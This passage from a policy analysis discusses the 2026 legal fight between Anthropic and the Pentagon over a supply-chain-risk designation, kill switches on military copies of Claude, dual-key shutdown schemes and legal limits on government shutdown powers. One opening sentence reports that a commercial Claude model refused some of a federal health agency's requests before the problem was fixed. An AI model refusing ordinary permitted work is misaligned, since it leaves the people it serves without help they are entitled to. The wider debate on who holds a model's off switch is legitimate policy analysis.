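Anthropic's answer is also limited to models that run on systems it does not control. It can switch off its ordinary commercial service, as it did in June. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Rita Lin saw no sign of malice. Still, government staff who rely on a commercial model can lose some or all of its help because of a company's decision. The Pentagon had avoided most of this risk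 by running its own copies.

Running separate copies creates a safety risk. If a military copy of Claude behaved dangerously, Anthropic could advise the department, but only someone at the department or its cloud provider could stop the copy.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that a supplier that argues openly about its contract is not an adversary.

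The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. In April, it refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of interfering with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*. On 25 September, they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

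This second law covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. The judges said the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law was aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

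For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their military work. The California ruling still protects Anthropic against the much wider bans covering other agencies and contractors' unrelated business. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

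If the September decision stands, it could discourage companies from keeping a kill switch on model copies they supply to the military. A company that can stop a military system has more control over it than one that only trained the model to refuse some tasks, and the majority treated good intentions as irrelevant. A law that requires operators to be able to stop their models should therefore specify who holds the switch on military copies. Otherwise a company might be legally required to keep a switch and then lose its contracts under another law for having it.

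### Would two keys satisfy both sides?

The Pentagon objects to a kill switch that only the company holds, and companies have reason to object to one that only the government holds. There is more evidence for the companies' fear. The government used its purchasing power against Anthropic, a critic, in February and took the company's newest models offline in June, but nobody has shown that Anthropic ever interfered with a military model. A different supplier, however, might keep more access to its models and use it to interfere. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a system they depend on.

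If the state and the company both had to agree before a model could be stopped, neither could use a shutdown as a threat, which is what each fears from the other. But needed shutdowns fail most often under this rule. Letting either party stop the model alone avoids that problem but lets each threaten the other with a shutdown.

The leverage in a shutdown comes mainly from the power to keep the model off, because a shutdown that ends within two days gives an official little to bargain with. Giving both parties a veto over the restart would therefore be a mistake in a political dispute. The conflict would be easier to manage if either party could stop the model for a short period, but a court or another independent body decided whether it stayed off.

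A dual-key arrangement would run into trouble on classified systems, because a company that can't see how the military uses its model can't judge whether to stop it. Cleared employees could hold a key inside the secure site, and Anthropic did have clearance for top secret work. But these employees would see only what the department chose to show them, so their agreement to a shutdown would be weak evidence that it was justified, and they might refuse one because they lacked the facts.

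In wartime, the military cannot wait for a supplier's consent to stop a model or to use it. Michael says that Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that the department call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its red lines. A commander facing incoming missiles could not rely on such a call, or accept a sudden shutdown ordered by a company. For combat systems, the military should hold the keys, and the outside check has to come before use, when the contract is signed and the model tested, or afterward, when investigators review what happened.

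The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about which tasks Claude should do while it was running, so two keys would not have settled their dispute. The Pentagon already decided which model to install on its own systems and could presumably stop it without Anthropic's help.

### Which restraints would have made a difference?

Legislators who give officials a shutdown power can limit it in several ways, and the disputes of 2026 provide some evidence about which limits work.

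The wording of the trigger mattered most. Two courts looked at the same conduct by the same company under different laws, one that required an "adversary" and one that could apply to anybody. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. A shutdown law that let officials act against a model that "threatens national security" would probably protect a company as little as the broader law did. A law that required specific evidence of imminent physical harm would have made the June order much harder to issue.

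The requirement for written findings did not stop Hegseth, who simply stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but it helped Anthropic in court. Judge Lin could point out that nothing in the record showed anyone had considered an alternative, and the memo's claim about live access turned out to be wrong. The June letter gave no supporting facts. If the law had required them, the government would have had to reveal its evidence to a judge or risk losing the order.

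Notifying the legislature did less. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that omitted the legally required discussion of alternatives, and Congress did not ask for more. Notice works only if a recipient objects. A rule that ended an order unless a committee voted to continue it would be stronger, but a committee run by the president's party might approve the order without much thought.

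Automatic expiry could have helped Anthropic, because the government's case changed quickly. The designation was permanent. If it had lapsed after 30 days, the department would have had to justify it again in early April, and by then Michael had stopped claiming that Anthropic could shut Claude off. Expiry is less useful if an official can renew an order by signing it again, so renewal should require current evidence and, after about the first week, a judge's approval.

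Court review was too slow for a shutdown. Judge Lin acted 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a case of this size. If Anthropic had sued on the first day of the June suspension, a ruling at that speed would have lifted it only one day before it ended. The appeals court took 200 days to decide. The House bill would let a company go to that court but sets no deadline for a ruling. California's rule for communications shutdowns is a better model because it makes officials go to a judge within hours instead of leaving the company to sue.

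An independent keyholder, such as a phone company or a court, would probably have stopped BART from cutting off its passengers. A keyholder would have made no difference to the Pentagon's designation, which did not need a key, but an independent reviewer might have. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Someone with no stake in the contract could have asked the company whether it could reach the model. Judge Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if the department had asked.

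But correcting the mistake might not have changed the outcome. The majority in Washington excused the department's procedural failures because a better process would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The official giving the order can overrule a reviewer who works for them, so the law would have to let an outsider block the order, or at least its extension beyond the first few days.

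These limits won't work if officials can get the same result under another law. In February, Hegseth chose between a procurement rule and the Defense Production Act, and in June, the Commerce Department used export controls. The 2011 internet bill would have forbidden a shutdown under one new law but left the old wartime power available. If Congress creates a shutdown power for AI with careful restraints, it should also bar officials from using procurement, export or wartime powers to shut down a commercial model without meeting the same conditions.
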